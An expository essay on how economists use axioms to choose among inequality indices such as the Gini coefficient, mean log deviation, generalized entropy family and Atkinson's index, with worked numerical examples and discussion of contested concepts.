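# Choosing a formula for a contested value by axioms

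## Why one value can have several formulas

An inequality index is a function that takes a list of incomes and returns one number for the amount of inequality in the list. The best known, the Gini coefficient, comes from work Corrado Gini published in 1912, and economists have since proposed many others. Two indices can rank the same two countries, or one country in two different years, in opposite orders. Economists have dealt with this largely by the axiomatic method, in which they write down general conditions, or axioms, that an acceptable index should meet, and then work out which formulas meet them.

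The same problem arises beyond income, whenever someone wants to put a value such as equality or fairness into a calculation. They need a formalization, meaning a formula or formal condition offered as the precise meaning of the value. People can talk about inequality without one, but the designers of a program that searches for the best policy or allocation have to tell it what to optimize, and they can't tell it to reduce inequality until someone has picked a way of computing inequality. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain that computational systems often deal with things nobody can observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so their designers have to make assumptions to get from the idea to a measurement. They argue that many of the harms discussed by researchers on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between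 the two.

### What makes a value contested

Some disagreements about a word end once people notice that they are using it for two different things. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) argues that disagreements about art, democracy and social justice continue even after each side understands how the other uses the word. Both sides have respectable arguments, and no argument settles the matter.

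Gallie required a concept of this kind to be appraisive, meaning that to apply the word is to credit something with an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves. The concept must also be open, in that new circumstances may modify it in ways nobody can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and must have some appreciation of the criteria those others use. Gallie added two conditions to exclude concepts that are merely confused. All parties must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what was good in that exemplar.

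Gallie's illustration was an invented championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or referees, and the championship goes to whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and another on swerve. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team gives some weight to each quality, but the teams differ over how much.

Inequality is an odd case because the word can neutrally describe how spread out some numbers are, but it becomes contested when people use it as a complaint. It then has the complexity Gallie had in mind, because an income distribution has several parts, and people who object to inequality may care most about the destitution of the poorest, the distance of the richest from everyone else, or the gaps in between.

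Harris, in *The incoherence of essentially contested concepts*, disputes the stronger part of Gallie's thesis, that the disputes are endless by nature. He argues that the requirements for calling a concept essentially contested undermine that diagnosis, because either there is no persistent disagreement, or there is enough common ground to end it, or each inquirer has to hold contradictory positions. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, works with contested concepts and leaves the word "essentially" aside. That seems safer here, because the difficulty about formulas arises as soon as people share a word and reject each other's way of making it precise, whether or not they could eventually agree. Brun also discusses a popular way of describing such cases, which borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which the parties share, and the rival conceptions by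 which they spell it out.

### Indices and orderings

A distribution of income among n people is a list, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). An inequality index I assigns a number I(x) to every such list, and these numbers rank the distributions by how unequal they are, with ties allowed. Different indices can produce the same ranking. For example, squaring the Gini coefficient changes the numbers but not the ranking, and Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, remarks that economists do not usually offer a formal argument for one version over the other. The ranking is enough for comparing distributions, but not when a program weighs inequality against something else, such as total output, because replacing an index by its square can then change which option comes out best.

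A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, a rule might rank one distribution as less unequal than another only if two chosen indices both give it the lower number. When the indices conflict, the rule leaves the pair unranked, which is different from ranking the two distributions as equally unequal. No single index can reproduce this, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

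### The four basic axioms

Most modern work on inequality starts from four axioms, which Cowell sets out together. An example with two people, one with 2 units and the other with 8, is enough to illustrate them.

- **Anonymity.** It does not matter which person holds which amount, so (2, 8) and (8, 2) are equally unequal.
- **The population principle.** Copying the whole population leaves inequality unchanged, so (2, 8) and (2, 2, 8, 8) are equally unequal. This lets economists compare a small country with a large one.
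- **The principle of transfers**, or Pigou-Dalton principle. A transfer from a richer to a poorer person that does not swap their ranks reduces inequality, so (3, 7) is less unequal than (2, 8).
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves inequality unchanged, so (2, 8) and (20, 80) are equally unequal. The choice between dollars and cents then makes no difference.

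Accepting these conditions, even though they seem modest, already excludes some conceptions of the value. Gallie found two rival descriptions of social justice in common use. In one, people should get what they merit, and in the other, those who cooperate should share the product so that all can live decently. Anonymity rules out the merit-based description, because an index that satisfies it cannot depend on whether the person with 8 units earned them.

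Scale invariance conflicts with translation invariance, the axiom that adding the same amount to everyone leaves inequality unchanged. Under translation invariance, (2, 8) is as unequal as (12, 18), because the gap is still 6. The two axioms can't both hold alongside the principle of transfers. Multiplying (2, 8) by two thirds gives (4/3, 16/3), and adding 5/3 to each amount then gives (3, 7). If neither step changed inequality, (3, 7) would be as unequal as (2, 8). But (3, 7) is also what results when the richer person in (2, 8) gives 1 to the poorer, so the principle of transfers requires it to be less unequal.

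### The Lorenz curve

A graph can show much of the same information. The Lorenz curve plots the share of total income held by the poorest fraction of the population, for every fraction from 0 to 1. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal, since the poorest 30 percent then hold 30 percent of the total. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal. For the incomes (2, 8), it passes through the point where the poorest half of the population holds 20 percent.

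The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area of the whole triangle under the diagonal. For incomes of 2 and 8, that is 0.15 divided by 0.5, or 0.3. The curve plots shares of income against shares of population, so it doesn't depend on names, head counts or units of currency. Any measure computed from the curve alone therefore satisfies anonymity, the population principle and scale invariance.

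### Twenty units among four people

Suppose a program has to choose between three ways of dividing 20 units among four people:

A = (1, 6, 6, 7)
B = (3, 3, 4, 10)
C = (3, 5, 5, 7)

A and B both have a mean of 5. In A, one person has almost nothing and the others have nearly equal amounts. In B, one person has half of the total and the rest are fairly poor.

Three standard indices can do the ranking, and all three satisfy the four axioms. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people's incomes, taken over all n² ordered pairs and divided by twice the mean:

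G = (1 / 2n²μ) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

In A the six pairs of people have gaps of 5, 5, 6, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 18. Each pair counts twice among the 16 ordered pairs, so the average gap is 36/16 = 2.25, and dividing by 10 gives 0.225.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Its square is easier to handle and ranks distributions in the same way:

CV² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² / μ²

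For A the deviations from the mean are −4, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 22, the average is 5.5, and dividing by 25 gives 0.22.

The mean log deviation uses the natural logarithm of each person's income relative to the mean:

MLD = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(xᵢ / μ)

In A, the poorest person has a fifth of the mean and contributes 1.609 to the sum. The other three have more than the mean, and each contributes a small negative amount. The sum is 0.908, and a quarter of that is 0.227.

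| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Squared coefficient of variation | Mean log deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 6, 6, 7) | 0.225 | 0.22 | 0.227 |
| B = (3, 3, 4, 10) | 0.275 | 0.34 | 0.138 |
| C = (3, 5, 5, 7) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.044 |

If only A and B are available, a program that minimizes the Gini coefficient or the squared coefficient of variation picks A, and the poorest person gets 1. A program that minimizes the mean log deviation picks B, and the poorest person gets 3. If C is available too, every version picks C.

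Splitting the change from A to B into two steps, through C, shows why the indices conflict. A becomes C when each of the two middle people gives one unit to the poorest. By the principle of transfers, this reduces inequality, and all three indices fall. C becomes B when the middle two give a total of three units to the richest. This increases inequality, and all three indices rise. The indices move in the same direction at each step and differ only in how far they move. The Gini coefficient falls by 0.075 in the first step and rises by 0.125 in the second. The mean log deviation falls by about 0.18 and rises by only 0.09, because the logarithm is steep near zero and the poorest person's gain therefore counts heavily. The four axioms don't determine how much a gain at the bottom should count against a gain at the top.

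The Lorenz curves show the same pattern. At one, two and three people out of four, C's curve passes through 15, 40 and 65 percent of the total, A's through 5, 35 and 65 percent, and B's through 15, 30 and 50 percent. C's curve is never below the other two, which cross each other.

### The same conflict in official statistics

Such conflicts occur in national data. *Getting the measure of inequality* (Jenkins, 2024) uses household data to show that how much British income inequality has changed since about 1990 depends on the index. It is often said, including by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that inequality has hardly changed. Between 1990 and 2018 the Gini coefficient rose by 3 percent, while the Theil index, a relative of the mean log deviation that responds more to top incomes, rose by 21 percent. The ratio of the income at the 90th percentile to the income at the 10th fell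 from 4.38 to 4.04, but this ratio ignores changes within the richest tenth and so violates the principle of transfers. The absolute Gini, which gives up scale invariance by not dividing by the mean, rose by around a third over the last 25 years of the series.

The sizes of these percentages need careful interpretation, because the same data would have shown a rise of 6 percent instead of 3 if statisticians had published the square of the Gini coefficient. Such a choice does not change whether an index rises or falls, but two different indices can still move in opposite directions. Cowell and Flachaire (2018), in *Inequality Measurement and the Rich*, report that between 2013 and 2014 the American Gini coefficient fell by 0.64 percent while the mean log deviation rose by 2.05 percent.

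They trace results like this to the fact that the Gini coefficient can fall when someone with an above-average income gets richer, which many people would find strange. For example, suppose seven people have incomes of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10) and the fifth person's income rises from 5 to 7. That person was already above the mean of 4.86, so this moves the incomes away from equality. But the Gini coefficient falls from 0.361 to 0.357, because the mean in its denominator also grows. The mean log deviation rises from 0.254 to 0.263.

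A milder version appeared in news coverage of the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*, released in September 2025 with figures for 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported no significant change in inequality by the Gini index. The New Republic covered the same release under the headline "Income Inequality Is Going in the Wrong Direction Again". Incomes at the 90th percentile had risen by 4.2 percent, while those in the middle and at the bottom only kept pace with inflation.

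The choice of index does not always change the ranking. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* notes that the common measures generally agree when economists compare countries. Brazil is more unequal than Norway on any of them. The measures are more likely to disagree when two distributions are similar, such as those of one country a few years apart. A program that compares thousands of candidate policies will encounter many such pairs.

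### Four answers

If four axioms allow too many indices, one response is to derive the formula by adding axioms until only one formula or one family remains. Cowell and Flachaire add the requirement that inequality rise whenever a single person moves away from equality. They conclude that the mean log deviation is the only scale-invariant index that meets both this requirement and the principle of transfers. Adding a different axiom, about splitting a population into groups, leads to the generalized entropy family.

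Others prefer to stipulate a formula and say that they have done so. Anyone who uses Atkinson's index, for example, has to choose a number that sets how much extra weight worse-off people get, and critics can see and dispute that choice.

One can also rank distributions only where the formulas agree. Lorenz dominance, which compares whole Lorenz curves, ranks C as more equal than both A and B but does not rank A against B.

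The last answer is that no single formula is enough. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), paraphrasing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, holds that fairness cannot be equated with 0.78 or any other number, because its meaning varies with culture, institution, situation and person.

Gallie identified three of these in 1956. He wrote that a philosopher faced with a contested term might discover a meaning that everyone can accept, propose one to which the disputants might decide to conform, or show that the contest is unavoidable. He did not include ranking only where the formulas agree, perhaps because seeing how far rival conceptions overlap requires something as definite as a Lorenz curve.

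## Letting axioms select the formula

Most people who report on inequality use the customary index, usually the Gini coefficient. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, remarks that this involves a certain amount of arbitrary ethical judgement. The axiomatic method is meant to let people examine that judgement. Most people can say whether inequality falls when a rich person gives money to a poor one, and can test their answer on two or three incomes, but hardly anyone has a view about whether an index should square deviations from the mean or take logarithms.

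Judging each case separately is not a good alternative, because the judgements can form a cycle. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2025) gives an example about which distribution is better overall. Someone may prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, and (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. They may then prefer (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. A formula that gives each distribution a number can't produce such a cycle. This is also true of bad formulas, so it supports using a formula but doesn't favour any particular one.

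To select a formula by axioms, economists look for a characterization theorem, which is a proof that exactly one formula, or one family of formulas, satisfies a set of axioms. The proof covers every possible formula, including those nobody has thought of. Anyone who dislikes the result has to give up one of the axioms, and can argue about which one. People who already use a formula can find out which axioms they have committed themselves to.

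### What each axiom removes

Nine well-known indices show how much the axioms exclude. The Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and the mean log deviation appeared in the example of A, B and C. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean μ, and the variance of logarithms applies the same operation to the logarithms of incomes. The remaining four are:

- Relative mean deviation: (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − μ| / μ
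- Theil index: (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) log(xᵢ/μ)
- Atkinson's index: 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), where ε > 0 sets the extra weight that worse-off people get
- Kolm's index: (1/κ) log[(1/n) Σᵢ e^(κ(μ−xᵢ))], where κ > 0 has a similar role

All nine satisfy anonymity. They also satisfy the population principle if the variance divides by n. The sample variance, which divides by n − 1, fails the principle because it gives 18 for (2, 8) but 12 for (2, 2, 8, 8).

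| Index | Principle of transfers | Scale invariance | Translation invariance | Additive decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coefficient of variation | yes | yes | no | after squaring |
| Variance of logarithms | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative mean deviation | no | yes | no | no |
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theil index | yes | yes | no | yes |
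| Mean log deviation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Atkinson's index | yes | yes | no | after a transformation |
| Kolm's index | yes | no | yes | after a transformation |

The principle of transfers rules out two of the formulas. The relative mean deviation does not change when one person transfers money to another on the same side of the mean. If the person with 7 in (1, 6, 6, 7) gives half a unit to someone with 6, the relative mean deviation stays at 0.4.

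The variance of logarithms can even rise when a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one should lower it. Suppose four people have (1, 1, 10, 20) and the richest gives 5 to the second richest, which makes (1, 1, 15, 15). The variance of logarithms rises from 1.815 to 1.833. Because the logarithm compresses high incomes, closing the gap between the two rich people lowers the variance only a little. The transfer also raises their average logarithm, which puts them further from the two poor people and increases the variance by more. This fault is hard to notice by looking at the formula, but testing the formula against an axiom about transfers reveals it.

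Scale invariance rules out the variance and Kolm's index. Five indices in the table remain, but infinitely many others also satisfy the four basic axioms. Atkinson's index is a different index for each value of ε, and any weighted average of two indices that satisfy the axioms also satisfies them.

### Relative or absolute inequality

Scale invariance and translation invariance can't both hold alongside the principle of transfers, as (2, 8) and (3, 7) showed. The conflict goes deeper, because even without the principle of transfers, no continuous index can satisfy both axioms unless it gives every distribution the same number. Take any distribution x of n incomes, and let d be a positive number. Adding d to every income leaves the index I unchanged, and so does dividing every income by d afterwards:

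I(x) = I(x + d) = I(1 + x/d)

I(x) does not depend on d, so we can make d as large as we like. As d grows, every term xᵢ/d shrinks towards zero, and by continuity I(1 + x/d) tends to I(1, 1, …, 1). So I(x) equals I(1, 1, …, 1) for every x.

Continuity is necessary here. An index that is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 otherwise satisfies both invariance axioms but ignores any transfer that stops short of full equality. The standard deviation divided by the average gap between two people also satisfies both axioms, but it measures the shape of a distribution rather than how unequal it is, so (2, 8) and (4.9, 5.1) get the same value.

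The choice between scale invariance and translation invariance mostly affects how we judge economic growth. Cowell gives average household incomes in the United States for 1974 and 2004, in 2004 dollars. In 1974 the poorest fifth had $9,324 and the richest fifth $95,576. Over the next thirty years the overall average grew by 38 percent, with the poorest fifth gaining 10.1 percent and the richest 58.6 percent, so inequality rose on either view. If every household had gained 38 percent, no scale-invariant index would have changed. But the gap between the two averages would have widened from about $86,000 to $119,000, and any translation-invariant index satisfying the principle of transfers would have risen. If every household had instead received the same number of extra dollars, the scale-invariant indices would have fallen and the translation-invariant ones would not have changed.

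The usual argument for scale invariance is that the choice between dollars and cents should make no difference, but a less demanding axiom can meet that concern. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* distinguishes scale invariance from unit consistency, which requires only that a change of units leave the ranking of distributions unchanged. The variance satisfies unit consistency because switching from dollars to cents multiplies every variance by 10,000, which preserves their order. So someone concerned only about the choice of currency unit could still use an absolute measure such as the variance.

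Changing the unit of income can change how Kolm's index ranks two distributions. At κ = 0.1, the index is 0.30 for A = (1, 6, 6, 7) and 0.38 for B = (3, 3, 4, 10), so B is more unequal. Recording the same incomes in a unit a tenth the size, with κ still at 0.1, reverses this ranking. Users therefore have to convert κ along with the incomes.

Cowell accepts the currency argument but doubts that scale invariance suits the assessment of redistribution at different stages of growth. A change in income shares that reduces inequality in a poor society might not count as a reduction once everyone is prosperous. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* treats relative concepts, absolute concepts and intermediate compromises within a single framework. A simple intermediate index is the variance divided by the mean, which rises when all incomes double and falls when everyone gets the same extra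 amount. The other basic axioms don't settle which view to adopt, so a designer has to decide whether proportional growth makes a society more unequal. Most of the literature assumes that it does not, and the rest of this derivation does the same.

### Adding decomposability

Analysts often want to know how much of a country's inequality lies between its regions and how much lies within them. Additive decomposability is the axiom that an index always allows this. Divide the population into any set of groups, write xⱼ for the incomes in group j and μⱼ for their mean, and the total must be

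I(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ I(xⱼ) + I(μ₁, …, μ₁, μ₂, …, μ₂, …)

The sum on the left is the within-group part. The last term is the between-group part, the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean. The weights wⱼ may depend on the sizes and means of the groups, but not on how incomes vary inside them.

For example, A splits into (1, 6) and (6, 7), with means of 3.5 and 6.5. The mean log deviation is 0.357 in the poorer pair and 0.003 in the richer pair. Each pair has half the population, so the within-group part is the average of these two values, 0.180. The between-group part is the mean log deviation of (3.5, 3.5, 6.5, 6.5), which is 0.047. The two parts add up to 0.227, the mean log deviation of A as a whole.

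The Gini coefficient doesn't generally do this. Its standard breakdown weights each group by its share of the population multiplied by its share of income, and for the pairs above the parts do add up. But if we divide A into (1, 7) and (6, 6) instead, the within-group part is 0.075 and the between-group part is 0.1, while the total is 0.225. The remaining 0.05 arises because the incomes of the two groups overlap, and changing the weights does not fix this in general.

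Bourguignon, Cowell and Shorrocks worked out which indices pass. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, observed that decomposable measures differ only in the weights they give to inequality within groups. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived the whole class and showed that its scale-invariant members form a family with a single parameter. This is the generalized entropy family:

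GE(α) = [1/(α² − α)] · [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The formula is undefined at α = 0 and α = 1, where its limits are the mean log deviation and the Theil index. At α = 2 it is half the squared coefficient of variation. Atkinson's index is a transformation of GE(α) with α = 1 − ε and ranks income distributions identically, so the theorem does not rule out its ranking.

### Why the formula has to be a power

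Decomposability, a condition about adding up groups, determines the shape of the formula because it limits how much other people can matter. If we treat any two people as a group and one gives the other some money, their mean stays the same, so the between-group part and all the weights stay the same too. Total inequality then changes only by the pair's weight times the change in inequality within the pair. Everyone else's incomes affect this result only through the overall mean.

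Shorrocks proved that an index of this kind has to be a sum with a separate term for each person:

I(x) = [1/θ(μ, n)] Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f(μ)]

Here θ is a scaling factor that depends only on the mean and the number of people, and f is some strictly convex function.

Scale invariance then determines f. Multiply all incomes by t. The index must not change, so the sum may change only by a factor that θ can cancel, and this factor must be the same for all distributions with the same mean. The effect of a small transfer on the sum depends on the curvature of f, meaning its second derivative f″. So the curvature has to satisfy

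f″(tx) = h(t) · f″(x)

for some function h. In other words, rescaling has to change the curvature by the same factor at every income. Among continuous functions only powers behave like this, so f″(x) is proportional to x^(α−2) for some number α. Integrating twice gives x^α, except that α = 0 gives −log x and α = 1 gives x log x. Any constant or linear term left over from the integration cancels, because deviations from the mean add up to zero. Fine obtains the same list of functions by solving a differential equation.

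If we assume translation invariance instead, adding d to every income has to change the curvature by the same factor at every income level. The function is then either exponential, which leads to Kolm's index, or has constant curvature, which gives the variance. So decomposability leaves one family for each of the two invariance axioms, and the designer chooses between them by answering the question about growth.

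### Alpha still matters

The theorem reduces the choice among all possible formulas to the choice of one number, α, but that choice can still reverse a ranking. At α = 0, which gives the mean log deviation, A is clearly more unequal than B. At α = 1, B is slightly more unequal, at 0.149 to A's 0.147. The ranking reverses at an α of about 0.97.

Alpha determines where in the distribution a transfer has the most effect. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The person with 3 could give one unit to the person with 1, or the person with 9 could give one unit to the person with 7. Either transfer would close a gap of 2 between neighbours.

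| Index | Fall when 3 gives to 1 | Fall when 9 gives to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GE(0), mean log deviation | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| GE(1), Theil index | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| GE(2), half the squared coefficient of variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GE(3) | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Many people think that the transfer among the poor should count for more. The transfer sensitivity axiom requires a transfer of a given size, across a given income gap, to reduce inequality more when it takes place at lower incomes. In the generalized entropy family, this holds exactly when α is less than 2. The axiom rules out the coefficient of variation (α = 2) and every measure with a higher α, but it doesn't settle how to rank A and B, because their ranking reverses at a value of α well below 2.

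Conditions on the group weights are stricter. In the generalized entropy family, the weight of group j is its population share multiplied by (μⱼ/μ)^α. The weights add up to 1 in every case only if α is 0 or 1. For the pairs (1, 6) and (6, 7), for example, α = 2 gives weights of 0.245 and 0.845, which add up to 1.09. At α = 0 each weight is the group's share of the population, and at α = 1 it is the group's share of total income. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), which applies these indices to the apportionment of seats in the US House of Representatives, argues that decomposability is of little use unless the weights have a sensible interpretation. It also reaches the indices at α = 0 and α = 1 through a stronger condition, recursivity.

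Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, describes problems that arise when analysts combine an index with the wrong weights. One is that the between-group part of inequality can be negative. Suppose three people have incomes of 1, 7 and 5, with the first two in one group and the third in another. The Theil index is 0.200. If we weight the first group by its population share of two thirds, the within-group part is 0.211, which leaves a between-group part of −0.01. Taken literally, this means that the difference between the groups' means reduces inequality. Komarova finds such negative values for the coefficient of variation and the Theil index under population weights, and for the mean log deviation under income weights.

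People usually interpret the within-group part as the inequality that would remain if the differences between group means disappeared. This is exactly true of the mean log deviation (α = 0) but not of the Theil index (α = 1), which is a good reason to prefer α = 0. In A, with the pairs (1, 6) and (6, 7), the within-group part of the Theil index is 0.101, but if we rescale both pairs to a mean of 5, the Theil index is 0.143. The Theil index weights each group by its share of income, and equalizing the means increases the share of the poorer pair, which is the more unequal one. The mean log deviation uses population shares, which don't change, so the remaining inequality is the same 0.180 that the decomposition gave. If the usual interpretation has to be literally true, we must therefore use the mean log deviation, which Cowell and Flachaire reached by a different route.

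Minimizing the Theil index favors A, while minimizing the mean log deviation favors B, which gives the poorest person three times as much. But it would be strange to justify tripling someone's income on the grounds that population shares make the group accounts easier to read. Transfer sensitivity at least concerns how much poor people's gains should count, which is what A and B differ over, but it is too weak to rank them.

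### Weighting by rank

The Gini coefficient is not in the generalized entropy family, but it has its own axioms. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, write it as a weighted sum of income shares, with weights that depend only on rank. For four people, the weights are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, from poorest to richest. The shares in A are 0.05, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35, so the weighted sum is 0.225. Using any other weights that increase with rank gives the extended Gini family.

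Aaberge (1993), in *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings*, derives rank weights from an independence axiom borrowed from the theory of choice under risk. If one Lorenz curve is at least as good as another, mixing both with a third curve in the same proportions must not change their ranking. Aaberge gives the example of two countries that impose a proportional tax at the same rate and hand out the revenue according to the same relative distribution, without changing anyone's income rank. Whichever country was less unequal before the reform should still be less unequal after it. Together with completeness, continuity and respect for Lorenz dominance, this axiom yields indices that weight income shares by rank.

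The same argument works with the axes of the graph swapped. Aaberge's dual independence axiom mixes the population shares that correspond to given income shares, instead of the income shares that correspond to given population shares. In a society with one poor group and one rich group, people who accept only the original axiom care more about how many are poor, while people who accept only the dual axiom care more about how small the poor group's share of income is.

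Aaberge's theorem is that the Gini coefficient is the only index that satisfies both axioms. Wei disputes the proof, and one step does wrongly assume that two formulas producing the same ranking must be equal. But the conclusion can be reached another way, at least when the weights vary smoothly. The relative benefit of raising the Lorenz curve slightly at different points depends only on the cumulative population share at each point under the original axiom, and only on the cumulative income share under the dual axiom. A curve can combine these two shares in many ways, so both conditions can hold for every curve only if the benefit is the same at every point. The ranking then depends only on the area under the curve, which is what the Gini coefficient measures.

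Without the dual axiom, the earlier difficulty returns. The generalized Gini family, which Aaberge also discusses, has a parameter k, and raising it puts more weight on the poorest. At k = 1 it is the ordinary Gini coefficient, which ranks B as more unequal than A, but at k = 2 the ranking reverses, with A at 0.375 and B at 0.356. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) lists twelve "Gini axioms", and even these allow a family of indices and weighted averages of its members.

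No index belongs to both the extended Gini family and the generalized entropy family, even if we allow transformations. The effect of a small transfer depends on the two people's ranks in the extended Gini family and on their incomes in the generalized entropy family. So two researchers can accept all four basic axioms, each add one reasonable-looking independence condition, and end up with families that share no index.

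### Is decomposability only a convenience?

One objection is that decomposability largely determines which formula is selected, although it has little to do with what inequality means. It makes tables of regional inequality add up, which is useful to statistical offices but is not what people complain about when they complain about inequality. *A Note on Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Russell, 1985) strengthens the objection. In 1980 Cowell had derived the form of the decomposable indices from five conditions, including symmetry within groups. Russell proved that two of them, additivity and decomposability, are enough to imply that form, and remarked that economists often impose these two for analytical convenience.

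The best reply is that we can drop the additivity requirement and get nearly the same result. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that total inequality be calculable from each group's size, mean and inequality. The indices that meet this weaker condition are all transformed versions of additively decomposable ones. Cowell starts from a related condition, consistency, under which total inequality should rise if inequality rises in one group and everything else stays the same.

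Consistency seems to be part of what inequality means, but the Gini coefficient violates it. Suppose a country has two regions. Four people in the north have incomes of (3, 3, 8, 12), and two people in the south have 10 each. The northern incomes then change to (1, 5, 9, 11), with the same mean, while the southern incomes stay the same. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.308 to 0.327 in the north and stays at zero in the south, but it falls from 0.246 to 0.239 for the whole country. A government that set each region a target for reducing its Gini coefficient could therefore miss its regional targets even as the national coefficient fell. The mean log deviation rises both in the north and in the country as a whole.

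Someone who prefers the Gini coefficient can reply that the two richest northerners, who moved from 8 and 12 to 9 and 11, came closer to both southerners, who have 10. If inequality consists in the distances between people, those distances belong in the total, and the rise in inequality within the north can be smaller than the fall in the gaps between north and south. Consistency rules this out because it allows the south to matter only through its size, mean and internal inequality. The objection that decomposability is a mere convenience is therefore wrong. The axiom includes the substantive claim that the effect of a transfer between two people doesn't depend on who ranks between them, and people who think that inequality is about relative position have reason to reject it.

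The practical case for the axiom has also become weaker. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, could already split any index into parts that add up. But Komarova points out that these parts are average marginal effects and do not measure inequality within or between groups in the usual sense. Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, have now derived within-group and between-group terms that add up exactly to the Gini coefficient, and their decomposition is the only one that satisfies their axioms. A statistical office can therefore have regional tables that add up and still use the Gini coefficient, although the coefficient is still not decomposable in Shorrocks's sense and the reversal in the example remains.

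A new use can also add a condition that the whole generalized entropy family fails. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) proves that the family is not Sybil-proof. Sybil-proofness matters where one person can pose as several, as with online accounts. If the richer person in (2, 8) splits their holdings equally between two accounts, the data become (2, 4, 4), and the mean log deviation falls from 0.223 to 0.049 although nobody has given anything away.

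## Stating the value judgement openly as a rule or a parameter

A characterization theorem can narrow the choice to one family of formulas, but someone still has to pick the parameter. One view is that whoever picks it should be accountable for the choice and should announce it in a form others can check.

The idea goes back to the British economist Hugh Dalton. As Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, Dalton objected in 1920 to economists who measured inequality the way physicists and biologists measure the spread of a physical quantity. He argued that economists care about income because of its effects on welfare, so an index should show how much an unequal distribution reduces welfare. Gini replied that he and his Italian colleagues were estimating the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. In 1970 Tony Atkinson agreed with Gini that the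 subject was income inequality, but argued that some concept of social welfare underlies every index of it and that economists should discuss that concept directly.

A social welfare function gives each distribution a number for how good it is overall. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, warns that the name is misleading. In Atkinson's version, the number is a hypothetical independent judge's evaluation of the distribution, not a sum of people's utilities.

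Even the Gini coefficient corresponds to a function of this kind, one that weights incomes by rank. For four people the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from poorest to richest, and the weighted sum equals the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. If the four incomes were nearly equal, say (4.9, 5, 5, 5.1), someone using these weights would approve a tiny transfer from the richest person to the poorest even if almost six sevenths of it were lost on the way, because the poorest person's weight is seven times the richest person's. Most people who quote the Gini coefficient have probably never considered whether they agree with this. Some would, since Aaberge and colleagues regard the welfare justification for rank weights as no less convincing than the one for Atkinson's own index, but they can defend the weights only once someone has written them down.

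### The equally distributed equivalent

Atkinson drew a parallel with the theory of choice under risk, where a gamble is worth the sure amount that a person would accept in its place. The equally distributed equivalent of a distribution is the income which, if everyone had it, the judge would consider exactly as good as the actual distribution. A judge who dislikes inequality puts it below the mean, and Atkinson's index is the proportional shortfall:

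A = 1 − xₑ/μ

Here xₑ is the equally distributed equivalent and μ is the mean. To calculate xₑ we need a social welfare function. Atkinson used the average of u(xᵢ) over all n people, where u is a concave function, so that an extra unit of income counts for less the more a person already has. If the index must also be scale invariant, u has to be a power of income or a logarithm:

u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log x when ε = 1

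The equally distributed equivalent is then

xₑ = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

and at ε = 1 it is the geometric mean. The parameter ε is the judge's inequality aversion.

At ε = 2 the formula divides the number of people by the sum of the reciprocals of their incomes. For A = (1, 6, 6, 7) from the earlier example, the reciprocals add up to 1.476, so the equivalent is 4/1.476 = 2.71. For B = (3, 3, 4, 10) they add up to 1.017, and the equivalent is 3.93. Both distributions have a mean of 5, so this judge would give up 46% of the total in A to have the rest shared equally, but only 21% in B. These percentages are the values of Atkinson's index.

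Dalton had compared levels of welfare, dividing average utility by the utility of the mean income. The result depends on arbitrary features of the utility function. If utility is the logarithm of income, Dalton's formula gives the incomes (1, 6, 6, 7) an inequality of 0.141 when they are recorded in dollars and 0.037 when recorded in cents. Atkinson's formula instead divides one income by another, so the unit cancels.

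Atkinson's index is a transformation of the generalized entropy index with α = 1 − ε. For any ε other than 1, substituting one formula into the other gives

Atkinson's index = 1 − [(α² − α) · GE(α) + 1]^(1/α)

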